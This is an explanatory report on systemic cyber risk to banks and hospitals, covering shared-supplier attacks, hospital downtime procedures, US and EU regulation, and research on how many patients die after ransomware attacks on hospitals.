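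The supplier's customers sent fewer payments over Fedwire, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time each day. Other banks therefore received less money and risked running short, but the shortage did not spread beyond them. Banks with plenty of reserves drew them down, and others borrowed from other banks or from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which lends to banks against collateral.

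As in the first stage of the simulation, banks that had not been attacked received too little money. But reserves and borrowing prevented a crisis. They might not have been enough if the supplier had served the largest banks or if the outage had lasted for weeks.

### When many banks share a supplier

Eisenbach and colleagues also simulated an attack on a technology company that serves several large and medium-sized banks. The attack disabled all the client banks at once, and on average banks holding 60 per cent of assets became impaired, far more than after an attack on a single large bank. The client banks might have had no link to each other, such as loans, except that they bought from the same company.

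Finastra, which provides payment services to banks, disconnected its servers in March 2020 after an apparent ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments.

Supervisors worry more about the failure of a shared supplier than about the failure of a single bank, because customers and other banks can work around one closed bank much more easily than 20. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1 per cent chance of a week-long outage in a given year. If their risks are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one bank has an outage that year, but less than a 2 per cent chance that two or more do. If all 20 instead depend on one supplier with a 1 per cent risk, the chance of any outage falls to 1 per cent, but an outage would affect every bank. The expected number of bank outages is the same in both cases.

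Baker and Lee built an index of cyber vulnerability that covers roughly 5,000 financial institutions and their suppliers. A few of the largest firms account for most of the risk, and the biggest contributors among suppliers include Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Apple. These companies also have some of the highest totals of known flaws, partly because they make many products and researchers examine them closely. Their software may not be worse than a small supplier's, but a serious flaw in it would expose far more banks.

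As with the search for flaws in shared software, no single bank has enough reason to reduce this risk. In Baker and Lee's model, each firm bases its security spending on the harm it expects to suffer and ignores the harm its failure would do to others.

In a June 2026 International Monetary Fund note concerned mainly with attacks on many institutions at once, Adrian and colleagues warn that neither banks nor authorities fully know which suppliers matter most, because countries monitor dependence on suppliers unevenly and have few standard ways to measure it. Poorer countries rely on the same global software with fewer specialists to defend it.

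In the August 2026 letter mentioned in the first section, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Andrew Bailey warned that AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and so undermine confidence across the financial system. Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and is governor of the Bank of England. Martin reports that he told financial institutions and technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" and to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from empty machines. Bailey also called for coordinated measures on how companies release advanced models, because many countries have no safeguards for this.

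Neither the letter nor the IMF note predicts how likely such an event is. They describe how separate incidents could become a shared one, and the evidence that banks share suppliers is much stronger than the evidence that attackers could disable those suppliers for long. Even so, the advice to rehearse simultaneous failures at several firms is sound, because a plan that relies on borrowing another bank's systems or specialists won't work if that bank needs them too. According to UK Finance, a trade body, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for its tests of financial firms, with an emphasis on disruption at many firms at once.

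### Britain's worst-case scenario

In July 2026, the British government published its *National Risk Register 2026*, which describes the most serious risks to the country so that organisations can prepare for them. Martin reports that in one scenario, a sophisticated attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw enough money to threaten the stability of the financial system.

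This is a planning case, not a forecast. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk, after experts have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Emergency planners need to know how bad things could get, just as engineers need to design bridges for heavier loads than usual.

The estimate of years also needs some caution. In the previous edition, the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the UK government expected recovery from a similar attack to take months, with permanent loss or corruption of data "a strong possibility". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the wait of years for information in the 2026 edition refers to an attack on data centres. Either the government has become more pessimistic about financial infrastructure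 or press accounts have mixed up two scenarios.

In the 2025 edition's more detailed scenario, a hostile state or criminal group attacks one of the networks that process financial transactions and also encrypts an available backup. The network is completely unavailable for at least a week and partly unavailable for a few weeks more. Data loss is so likely because the scenario assumes that the backup has failed. An institution with a clean, disconnected copy would be in a much better position.

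The same edition has a separate scenario in which an attack takes a high-street bank offline for at least two days, followed by two more days of partial outage. Customers with only one account suffer most, and the government thinks a loss of confidence could lead to a bank run. Hilltop's disruption lasted longer than four days, but its customers could still pay by card.

The government put the likelihood of cyber attacks on infrastructure at 5 to 25 per cent. This figure is an average for a group of scenarios that includes attacks on banks, hospitals, ports and fuel supplies, so it is a poor guide to the chance of any one of them, such as the wiping of British bank records.

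### Why attacks have rarely caused bank runs

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 found that no cyber attack had yet caused a significant bank run, although smaller American banks had modest and fairly persistent outflows of deposits after attacks. The absence of runs suggests that people don't fear for their balances after every attack.

Deposit insurance gives customers with small balances little reason to rush to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. In the EU, a public guarantee normally covers up to €100,000 per customer at each bank if the bank fails, and the American limit is $250,000. A customer with €8,000 is therefore fully covered, but a company that keeps €3 million in one account for wages is covered for only a thirtieth of it.

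Deposit insurance also works less well when the problem is the records themselves. It applies when a bank fails, so customers can't claim merely because the app is down. If the bank does fail, the insurer needs to know how much each customer had, so even a fund with enough money to repay everybody could be unable to pay quickly if the ledger were damaged.

Central banks can lend to a sound bank that has run short of money, as the Federal Reserve did after the supplier attack. This helps other banks keep making payments while the attacked one recovers. But a loan doesn't restore a bank's records of what each customer owns. Central banks also normally want collateral, which a bank may have trouble offering if it can't show which loans and securities it holds.

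Payment systems, card networks and other banks hold much of the evidence needed to rebuild a bank's accounts, and customers have statements and receipts. An attacker would have to damage many separate sets of records to make most payments impossible to trace. This protection is weaker if one supplier keeps several of those sets or if the same flaw exposes them.

In an ordinary bank run, customers hurry because those who come first get paid and those who come last may not. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that a bank whose systems are down can't pay anybody, so customers have less to gain by being early. The danger of a run may be greater at banks that are still working. If people learn that an attack used a flaw in software that many banks share, customers of the other banks may withdraw their money while they still can.

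Brookings' *Cyber runs* notes that those who threaten the financial system include states and activists that are not necessarily seeking profit. A ransomware group needs the bank to survive long enough to pay, but a hostile government may prefer to create lasting doubt about the bank's records.

The small number of bank runs is good evidence that people tolerate outages of a few days, especially if their cards still work. It is much weaker evidence about how they would react to a long outage at a large bank or false balances at several banks, because there have been almost no such cases. Supervisors have reason to prepare for these events even though ordinary attacks have not led to them. A bank can regain trust after a loss of access by letting customers see and use their money again, but if its records had been altered, it would also have to convince customers that their balances were right.

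## What safeguards do hospitals rely on?

Hospitals use many of the same safeguards as banks, including network barriers, restricted logins and offline backups. But they have to relax some of these safeguards so that staff can act in an emergency, and they have less money and much less outside testing than banks. As a last resort, staff can switch to paper, often quickly. However, hospitals have traditionally planned for short failures, and a serious attack can keep systems down for weeks.

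### What a hospital's network joins together

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The admissions system assigns an identity number, and a doctor uses the electronic record to order a blood test and a scan. The laboratory's analyser reads the barcode on the sample and sends the result to the record, while the scanner sends its images to an archive. Before a nurse gives a drug, the pharmacy software checks it against the patient's allergies and other medicines. The billing system records charges throughout the visit.

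An analyser can still measure a blood sample accurately during a network outage, but the result is useless until it reaches the doctor with the right patient's name on it. The same networks also carry video appointments, insurance checks, payroll and building access, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' proposal *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025).

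A hospital can't close for maintenance, so its IT staff update a few systems at a time while the wards keep working. They also maintain equipment that lasts longer than the support for its software. If a scanner works for 15 years but its operating system receives patches for only ten, the hospital must either replace a working scanner or run it for five years with flaws that nobody will fix.

Even when a patch exists, a hospital usually can't install it on a medical device without the maker's involvement. The maker had to show that the device was safe as sold, and an untested update could change how the device measures a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't need to review a routine security update before its release, so it seldom causes delays. But the maker still has to write and test the update, and it may have stopped doing so for older models.

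### Working around devices that nobody can patch

Hospitals protect such devices mainly through segmentation. A scanner needs to receive a list of patients and send images to the archive, but it does not need to exchange data with the staff email system, so the hospital can block that connection.

To do this, the hospital has to know which devices it owns and which connections each one needs. That is a large task with 5,000 devices from 100 makers, and a technician who blocks the wrong connection could stop a heart monitor's alarm from reaching the nurses' station.

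### Logins that work in an emergency

Davy Preuveneers of the Belgian university KU Leuven told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that banks and hospitals treat inconvenience very differently. A bank can make a customer wait before raising a transfer limit, but a doctor can't wait for the record of a patient who has stopped breathing. Hospitals therefore relax some controls, and shared ward computers may stay logged in for a whole shift.

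Hospitals also use "break-glass" access, which lets a doctor open a normally restricted record in an emergency. The hospital reviews the decision later. This works for honest staff, who know they may have to explain themselves, but it does little to stop an intruder who is using a doctor's account and doesn't mind being discovered later.

Stricter logins can also fail if they don't fit how people work. If a nurse logs in 60 times in a shift and a second proof of identity takes 20 seconds each time, the nurse loses 20 minutes. Staff who lose that much time will look for ways around the second check. Preuveneers thinks banks could learn from hospitals' experience with this problem. A hospital could ask for the second proof once at the start of a shift and then let staff tap a badge, while keeping the full check for administrators and anyone connecting from outside.

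### Backups and read-only copies

Offline backups protect a hospital's records as they do a bank's, but a hospital has fewer outside sources for filling any gaps. Another bank will have a record of most missing payments. A family doctor may have a list of a patient's regular medicines, but probably only the hospital recorded the dose a nurse gave at 08:00. Hospitals also don't reconcile their records with other institutions each day, as banks do, so if someone deletes an allergy from a patient's record, no mismatch will reveal the change.

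Restoring everything takes time, and scans are especially large files, so it makes sense to restore patient identities, current medicines and laboratory systems first and old scans later.

While they wait, staff can use a read-only copy of key records, such as allergies, current medicines and recent results. The hospital refreshes this copy at regular intervals and makes it available on a few computers with their own printers and emergency power. The copy is always slightly out of date. If the last refresh was at 07:30 and the system failed at 09:00, the copy won't show a dose given at 08:00, and a nurse who relied on it alone could give the drug twice.

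A read-only copy also has to survive the attack. If it is on the main network, an intruder may lock it along with everything else. A copy held outside the hospital is safer, but staff need a separate internet connection to reach it.

### Moving to paper, step by step

Hospitals call a period without computers "downtime", and the paper and manual routines they use during it "downtime procedures". The procedures differ in detail but usually follow a similar order.

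The IT department reports the failure and estimates how long it will last. A senior manager on duty declares downtime, often after consulting the heads of nursing and medicine, and tells every ward by phone, radio or loudspeaker. After a cyber attack, the manager may also have to approve disconnecting systems that still work. Waiting could let the attack spread, but disconnecting too early takes away records that staff could have used.

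Each ward opens a box of paper forms and prints the latest summaries from the read-only copy. New patients receive identity numbers from a list set aside for downtime, so that no two people get the same number.

Doctors write orders by hand. One copy stays with the patient, and a runner takes another to the laboratory, the pharmacy or the scanning department. Staff write the patient's name and date of birth or identity number on every sheet, because a form without them may be impossible to match to the patient later.

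A nurse or pharmacist copies each patient's current prescriptions onto a paper drug chart, and a colleague checks the copy. They ask the patient and the previous shift about doses given since the last refresh. A pharmacist then checks by hand for allergies and dangerous drug combinations, which the software normally does in less than a second.

The laboratory prints its results or writes them down. Runners deliver routine results. The laboratory phones urgent ones to the ward, and the person who answers reads the result back. Radiologists may have to view scans on the scanner's own screen, which can limit how many they handle.

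When the computers are working again, the hospital tests them before the manager ends downtime. Staff first enter what the next doctor needs most, such as new allergies, diagnoses and drugs given, and they may scan the remaining pages as images. They have to record when each event happened as well as when they typed it in. They also have to mark completed orders as complete, or the system could prompt a nurse to give a drug that the patient received two days earlier.

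If a hospital with 400 patients produced 40 entries per patient per day for three weeks, it would have a backlog of 336,000 entries. Typing them in at 30 seconds each would take 2,800 hours, or a full week's work for 70 people, who would also have new patients to treat.

### How long can staff manage on paper?

The US government's SAFER guides, a set of voluntary checklists for electronic records, have recommended that wards keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours. Eight hours is reasonable for a power cut or a failed update, but in 2023 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, advised them to prepare for four weeks or longer after a cyber attack. A hospital needs extra staff as well as extra paper to last that long.

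The longer period is closer to what happens in serious attacks. *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, analysed 351 significant attacks on health organisations worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 137 caused lasting disruption, for days in 45 cases and for weeks in 92. The database leaves out many small incidents that hospitals contained within hours, but those don't test a downtime plan.

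In a 2016 survey by the HHS inspector general, almost all the American hospitals surveyed had a written plan for losing electronic records, but only about two thirds said it met all four of the legal requirements that the inspector general examined. Staff don't always follow such plans. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *Implications of electronic health record downtime*, studied 76 safety reports from periods of downtime. Staff hadn't followed the procedures, or had none to follow, in 35 of the reports, and had carried them out successfully in only 21. Staff write such reports when something goes wrong, so the true rate of success is probably higher.

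Practice at working on paper should help, particularly for clinicians who trained after hospitals went digital and have never run a ward that way. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must normally hold two emergency exercises a year, but these can simulate a flood or a fire rather than a computer outage. A one-hour exercise on a quiet afternoon also can't test whether night staff would still copy drug charts accurately in the third week of an outage.

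### Help from neighbouring hospitals

A hospital whose computer systems are down can send ambulances elsewhere, transfer patients and borrow staff. This works well in a city with several large hospitals. In the countryside, as SWP warns, diversion can make ambulance journeys much longer, and a long outage puts a sustained load on the remaining hospitals.

Regional help also works only if neighbouring hospitals' computers are running. In Romania in 2024, an attack on one shared record system forced 25 hospitals to work on paper, and 75 other facilities disconnected as a precaution. SWP expects dependence on shared systems to grow in Germany, where reforms are concentrating hospital care and its information systems in fewer places. A plan for regional help should therefore include at least one hospital that uses a different supplier.

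### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Main content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule (US) | Protection of electronic patient data, with backup and recovery plans | In force, last revised in 2013 |
| Proposed revision of the Security Rule (US) | Compulsory segmentation, encryption and yearly tests | Not final, with a target of July 2027 |
| Security law for new medical devices (US) | Makers must plan for patches and list software components | In force since March 2023 |
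| Cybersecurity Performance Goals (US) | 20 recommended safeguards | Voluntary |
| NIS2 directive (EU) | Risk management, incident reports and supplier checks | Binding, but some countries were late to adopt it |
| Hospital action plan (EU) | Shared services, guidance and possible vouchers | Under way |
| Data Security and Protection Toolkit (England) | Yearly assessment of NHS organisations | Compulsory |

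#### The United States

HIPAA is the American law on health data. Its Security Rule divides safeguards into "required" and "addressable". An organisation can decline an addressable safeguard, such as encryption, if it documents why the safeguard would be unreasonable and adopts a reasonable alternative where one exists. The rule requires backup and recovery plans, but testing them is only addressable.

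The proposed revision would remove most of this discretion. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists the main requirements, including a yearly inventory of equipment, a second proof of identity at login, separate controls for backups, and written procedures for restoring certain systems within 72 hours. Organisations would have to scan for known flaws every six months and have people try to break into their systems every year. Suppliers would have to tell a hospital within 24 hours of activating their own emergency plans.

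A 72-hour target is much stricter than the current rule, which sets no time limit. But a written procedure doesn't guarantee a fast recovery, and most of the disruptive attacks in the SWP analysis lasted well beyond three days.

HHS had planned to finish the revision in May 2026 but has reclassified it as a long-term action, according to *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) by the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic record systems. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thinks a substantially revised version in July 2027 is the most likely outcome (*HIPAA Rulemaking Delays*, 2026). HHS completed a separate HIPAA rule on privacy and coordinated care in late 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

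The law on new medical devices requires makers to monitor their products for flaws, have a way to release patches and give the FDA a list of software components. Such a list would help a hospital find a hidden copy of Java, for example. The FDA can refuse an application that lacks this information. But the law covers only devices that makers submitted for approval after 29 March 2023, so a scanner from 2015 can stay in use without meeting these requirements.

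HHS published voluntary cybersecurity performance goals in January 2024, ten "essential" and ten "enhanced." Staff training and a second proof of identity are essential goals, while network segmentation and security testing are only enhanced ones. A separate set of voluntary practices for health care was last updated in 2023 (EHR Association, *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"*, 2026), three years before Mythos Preview.

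The United States is also close to introducing a general duty to report serious cyber incidents. Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber security agency, sent the final rule for White House review on 1 October. The underlying law sets reporting deadlines of 72 hours for a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment.

#### Europe

The NIS2 directive covers 18 critical sectors, including health (O’Keeffe, 2026, *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice*). Hospitals within its scope must manage their cyber risks, check their suppliers and send a first warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 17 October 2024, but only six of the 27 had done so by early 2025, according to The Record.

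Germany followed in December 2025 (it-sa 365, 2026). In the summer of 2026, the European Commission took Ireland, France, Spain and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice over incomplete adoption (Kitson, 2026, *Ireland faces EU financial sanctions over NIS2 delay*). The French government put its bill on the National Assembly's agenda in September (Magrez, 2026, *Le Gouvernement accélère sur la déclinaison des règles européennes de cybersécurité*). Neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of a border could therefore have had different legal duties for more than a year.

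The EU's action plan offers hospitals help rather than imposing new duties on them. The European Commission's *A healthcare sector resilient to cyber threats* describes an early-warning service due in 2026, a rapid response service and vouchers that member states may give to smaller hospitals. The Record objected that the plan's support centre would provide guidance and a catalogue of services but no direct support.

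The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, has since received €6 million over three years to put that catalogue into practice, including services for detecting and responding to attacks. It has also published guidelines for buying secure equipment. If 10,000 hospitals shared the money equally, each would get €200 a year. Hospitals can get more from the money by sharing services, but it is too little to replace many old scanners.

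In England, NHS organisations assess themselves every year with the Data Security and Protection Toolkit. Since 2024, large ones have used a version based on the national Cyber Assessment Framework, in which they report whether they achieve certain results rather than whether they have taken particular measures. When the NHS issues a high-severity alert about a flaw, organisations are expected to respond within 48 hours and deal with it within 14 days, which is much faster than a typical round of patching.

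### How do hospitals compare with banks?

Surveys suggest that hospitals spend a smaller share of their IT budgets on security than banks do. In a 2021 survey of American health care by HIMSS, an industry association, the share was typically 6 per cent or less. Financial firms spent an average of 10.9 per cent in a 2020 survey by Deloitte and FS-ISAC, the financial sector's body for sharing threat information. The surveys used different samples, and both predate the recent advances in AI.

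The gap in staff can be much wider. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive told shareholders in 2019 that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cyber security and had more than 3,000 people working on it. Ireland's public health service had about 15 full-time cyber security staff when criminals attacked it in 2021, according to a review by the accountants PwC. As a share of total staff, the bank had roughly 100 times as many. The usual gap is surely smaller, because this compares one of the world's richest banks with an unusually underprepared health service.

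Hospitals were still short of money and skilled staff in 2026, according to ICT&health's *Hospitals under cyberattacks. “Less money, less protection”* (2026). In early 2025, European Commission official Christiane Kirketerp de Viron said that in Europe a "large majority of hospitals have never done a security risk assessment" (Infosecurity Magazine, *EU To Launch New Support Centre by 2026 to Boost Healthcare Cybersecurity*).

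American health regulators mostly investigate after a breach or complaint, whereas bank supervisors question banks continuously and can order changes before anything goes wrong. Health regulators also carry out audits, but the HHS inspector general found in 2024 that these had checked only eight of 180 HIPAA requirements, none of them technical safeguards.

The current Security Rule does not require American hospitals to undergo realistic attack tests, whereas Britain and the EU require selected banks to undergo them on their live systems. Such tests are also riskier in a hospital, where a mistake could interrupt a patient's treatment. Testers can use spare devices and copies of systems, but they may then miss weaknesses in the real ones.

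### Would stricter rules help poor hospitals?

HHS argues that voluntary guidance isn't enough, because breaches have kept growing despite many guidelines. It also considers most of the proposed requirements to be clearer versions of existing duties. For example, most software now includes encryption, so a hospital should rarely have a good reason to do without it. Stricter rules could also protect neighbouring hospitals, which have to treat extra patients when one hospital's computers fail but have no say in that hospital's security spending.

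Opponents reply that a rule doesn't provide the money or staff to carry it out. HHS put the first-year cost at about $9.3 billion, according to the National Law Review, and critics think that is too low. The EHR Association points to an estimate of two hours for a yearly compliance audit, and calculates that one maker of electronic records would need more than 12,700 hours to comply with the new rule, which is over six years' work for one person. The association's members would have to pay for this work, so they have a reason to estimate high, but two hours is not a credible estimate for checking an entire hospital.

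The proposal would strain small hospitals most. The required scans and break-in tests would apply regardless of size, according to *The hospital cyber crackdown explained* in Becker's Hospital Review, and some small providers have nobody who works only on security. In December 2025, more than 100 health organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal.

The timetable is also disputed. If HHS published the final rule in July 2027, most of it would apply about eight months later, around March 2028. The EHR Association wants at least 18 months for the most complex requirements, because adding a second proof of identity to every system could mean replacing some equipment.

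The objections to the deadlines and uniform scope are stronger than those to the safeguards themselves. The association reports broad support for encryption, network segmentation and a second proof of identity, provided that hospitals get some flexibility. A sensible compromise would be to require these safeguards first on systems where an attack could stop care or expose the most records, and to help poor hospitals pay for them.

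In September 2026, Democratic senators reintroduced a bill that combines stricter cybersecurity standards with $1.3 billion for hospitals (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*). Split equally among roughly 6,000 American hospitals, the money would come to about $217,000 each, perhaps enough to employ one specialist for about a year. It would achieve much more if it went mainly to hospitals that can't afford basic protections. In Europe, Goodger and Kuiper of the European Policy Centre have suggested a €10 billion fund for the sectors most exposed to cyber threats, including health care.

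Regulating hospitals also can't fix everything that makes them vulnerable. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts blame industry consolidation as well as weak regulation and lack of money. A rural hospital could meet every requirement and still lose its records if a supplier that serves hundreds of hospitals fails.

### Can defensive AI make up for scarce staff?

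AI tools can filter deceptive emails, sort security alarms, search software for flaws and help staff investigate a break-in. Monitoring seems especially well suited to medical devices because they do much the same thing every day. If an infusion pump that has contacted only one server for three years tries to reach 50 others, software can raise an alarm even if nobody has seen that type of attack before.

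Staff still have to respond to alarms, including false ones. If a hospital has 5,000 devices and each causes one false alarm every 200 days, staff will get 25 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, these would take more than six hours a day, including weekends. A hospital with three IT workers would need better software or an outside company to handle them. The alternative is to disconnect devices automatically, which is risky when a device is keeping a patient alive.

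AI may also help hospitals install patches faster. In 2024, ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research, launched the UPGRADE programme with more than $50 million to develop tools that find flaws, create patches and test them on simulated hospital equipment. Testing patches this way could remove some of the danger of updating a live device. But the tools would have to simulate hundreds of device models accurately, and hospitals would still need the device manufacturers' cooperation.

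There is stronger evidence that defensive AI works on individual tasks than that it protects whole hospitals. AI has found real flaws in medical software, and it helped Hugging Face investigate a break-in quickly. Neither result shows that hospitals with such tools have fewer or shorter outages. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals with and without the tools, and count false alarms and interrupted treatments as well as attacks stopped.

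## What happens to patients when a hospital loses its digital records?

Most patients recover as they normally would, but care slows, mistakes become more likely, and some patients probably die as a result. The best estimate, based on ransomware attacks on American hospitals, is about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 older patients who were in hospital when an attack began, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from four to 21. Short outages have done much less measurable harm.

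### How missing records cause harm

Suppose an ambulance brings in a confused 80-year-old woman who has hit her head in a fall. The doctor would normally see in her record that she takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more likely, and that she is allergic to penicillin. Without the record, the doctor may not realise how urgently she needs a scan. If she later develops an infection, a nurse could give her penicillin.

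Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. One study reported that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to discover it later on the ward.

Test results arrive late, and sometimes with the wrong name on them. Laboratory staff in one study described more specimens with incorrect names and case numbers. A hospital worker on Reddit described four-hour delays for troponin blood tests, which help doctors recognise heart attacks.

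Some treatments can't be given using paper records alone. A radiotherapy machine needs a digital plan of where to aim, and staff need to know how many doses the patient has already had. If treatment stops partway through a course, the tumour can start growing again. Infusion visits at one cancer service initially fell by 63 per cent after an attack, and its doctors had to ration chemotherapy, giving priority to patients whose organs were at risk or whose pain was getting worse. Elsewhere, doctors reconstructed chemotherapy doses from memory.

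When a hospital turns ambulances away, patients with strokes, heart attacks or serious injuries spend longer on the road. Other patients deteriorate more slowly. Someone with diabetes, for example, may lose access to a glucose sensor or a repeat prescription at home, become dangerously ill, and arrive at a hospital whose laboratory is also disrupted. After an attack in New Zealand, the number of patients who had waited four months for planned surgery rose by 25 per cent.

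Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm, but this number doesn't measure how many patients attacks have hurt. They took 184 of the reports from Reddit posts, which are hard to verify, and most of the 59 studies describe what happened at one place without measuring how often it happened. Some cases are probably missing too, because hospitals often record safety incidents on the same computers that the attack has disabled.

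### When records are wrong

As with bank balances, a false entry is harder to notice than a missing one. If an intruder deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record, the pharmacy software will approve penicillin for that patient. A false blood group is easier to catch, because the laboratory normally tests a fresh sample before a planned transfusion.

There is very little evidence on how often false records harm patients. The attacks that Straw and colleagues describe mostly blocked access to records or exposed private ones. In Finland, a criminal blackmailed psychotherapy patients with their stolen notes, which contributed to one patient's suicide. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) discuss incorrect data and mention deaths after computer failures, but they give no number and don't attribute the deaths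 to deliberate tampering.

Criminals who want a ransom have little reason to alter records secretly, since the victim has to notice the attack before paying. That may explain why known cases of secret tampering are so rare. But a hospital could also mistake the results of tampering for ordinary human error, so the rarity of known cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

### How many more patients die?

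The strongest evidence on deaths comes from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked Medicare's billing records to a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021. An earlier version of the study (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals.

The researchers studied patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, and compared their death rate with that of patients whose stay had ended in the previous five weeks. They did not compare patients who arrived during an attack with those who arrived before it, because attacked hospitals send some of their most urgent cases elsewhere, which would make the comparison misleading.

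This creates another problem. People with long stays are more likely to be in bed on any given day, and they tend to be sicker. To remove that difference, the researchers made the same comparison at similar hospitals that had escaped attack, and subtracted one gap from the other:

extra death rate = (gap at attacked hospitals) − (gap at other hospitals)

The other hospitals were in the same state but a different hospital region, so they were unlikely to be treating diverted patients. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness and other differences. As a check, they repeated the analysis using hospitals that criminals attacked later.

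After ransomware attacks, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent, depending on the comparison group, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

According to the appendix by Neprash and colleagues, an average of 37 of every 1,000 patients in the main comparison died in hospital, and an attack added about 13 deaths per 1,000. The standard error of 4.4 per 1,000 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about four to 21 added deaths. Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital is very unlikely, even during an attack.

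The 34 per cent figure probably overstates the relative increase for these patients. The average of 37 deaths per 1,000 includes many people with short stays. Judging by the unadjusted figures in the appendix, the normal death rate among patients in bed on a given day was probably closer to 60 per 1,000, so thirteen extra deaths per 1,000 would be an increase of about a fifth. The absolute number is the better guide because it doesn't depend on which average is used.

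The researchers estimated that 69 to 76 Medicare patients died as a result of the attacks over six years, which is about one a month, or roughly one for every two hospitals attacked. The narrow range seems to reflect only the choice of comparison group. Including the confidence intervals would widen it to roughly 20 to 120. The estimate also excludes patients with other insurance, so the total number of deaths was probably higher.

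The main estimate is uncertain. Without the two largest attacks, it falls only slightly, to 11.5 extra deaths per 1,000, but its confidence interval then just includes zero. The result with the other comparison group remains above zero. The size of the effect also depends on the method, since the working paper's main estimate was 7.7 per 1,000.

The working paper also found no increase in deaths within 30 days. Some dying patients may have stayed in hospital when they would normally have gone home or to a hospice, so the attack changed where they died. Or there may have been a real increase in hospital deaths that was too small to stand out among all the deaths over a longer period. The data don't show which explanation is right, so it would be unwise to assume that every extra hospital death shortened a life by many years.

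However, the working paper found larger increases in mortality during the 31 attacks known to have diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care, as one would expect if disruption was causing the deaths. Overall, ransomware probably kills some patients, but the number is very uncertain.

### What happens at the hospital next door?

On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a group of four hospitals in San Diego County that handled about a quarter of the county's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,857 visits to two nearby emergency departments whose own computers were working normally.

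| At the two nearby departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment space | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 per cent, much more than total visits did, which suggests that many of the extra patients were seriously ill. The number of patients who gave up waiting more than doubled. But stroke patients got brain scans as quickly as before, so staff seem to have protected the most urgent care at the expense of people who could wait.

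The study has no comparison region, and daily visits after the attack were still about 10 per cent above their level before it. Part of the increase may therefore have had another cause, such as the season or the course of the pandemic. Dameff and colleagues had no data from the attacked hospitals or from the county's two other large hospital groups, and they did not measure deaths.

Other evidence supports the finding that patients move to neighbouring hospitals. In *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024), Abouk and Powell studied disruptive attacks in California from 2014 to 2020. Straw and colleagues report that Abouk and Powell found emergency visits fell for a time at attacked hospitals and rose at nearby ones.

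It is less clear whether patients at neighbouring hospitals die because of the crowding. The most alarming result comes from Pham and colleagues, as reported by Straw and colleagues. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function at hospitals near an attacked one fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent. A rate of 4.5 per cent could mean one survivor among 22 patients, in which case two or three more survivors would have made the fall much smaller.

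The Medicare study found no significant increase in deaths among patients already admitted to neighbouring hospitals. Both results can be right, because a patient on a ward already has a doctor and a nurse, while someone in cardiac arrest needs an ambulance and an emergency team within minutes.

All of this depends on there being another hospital nearby. In the United States, attacked rural hospitals were four to seven times as far from the nearest unaffected hospital, in both distance and travel time, as urban ones were. Neprash is now leading a study of attacks on rural hospitals and those that serve many poor patients (McDill (2026), in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

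### Short outages

WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, infected 34 hospital trusts in England. A researcher stopped its spread the same day, but disruption continued for about a week. Ghafur and colleagues found that infected trusts admitted 6 per cent fewer patients that week and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected.

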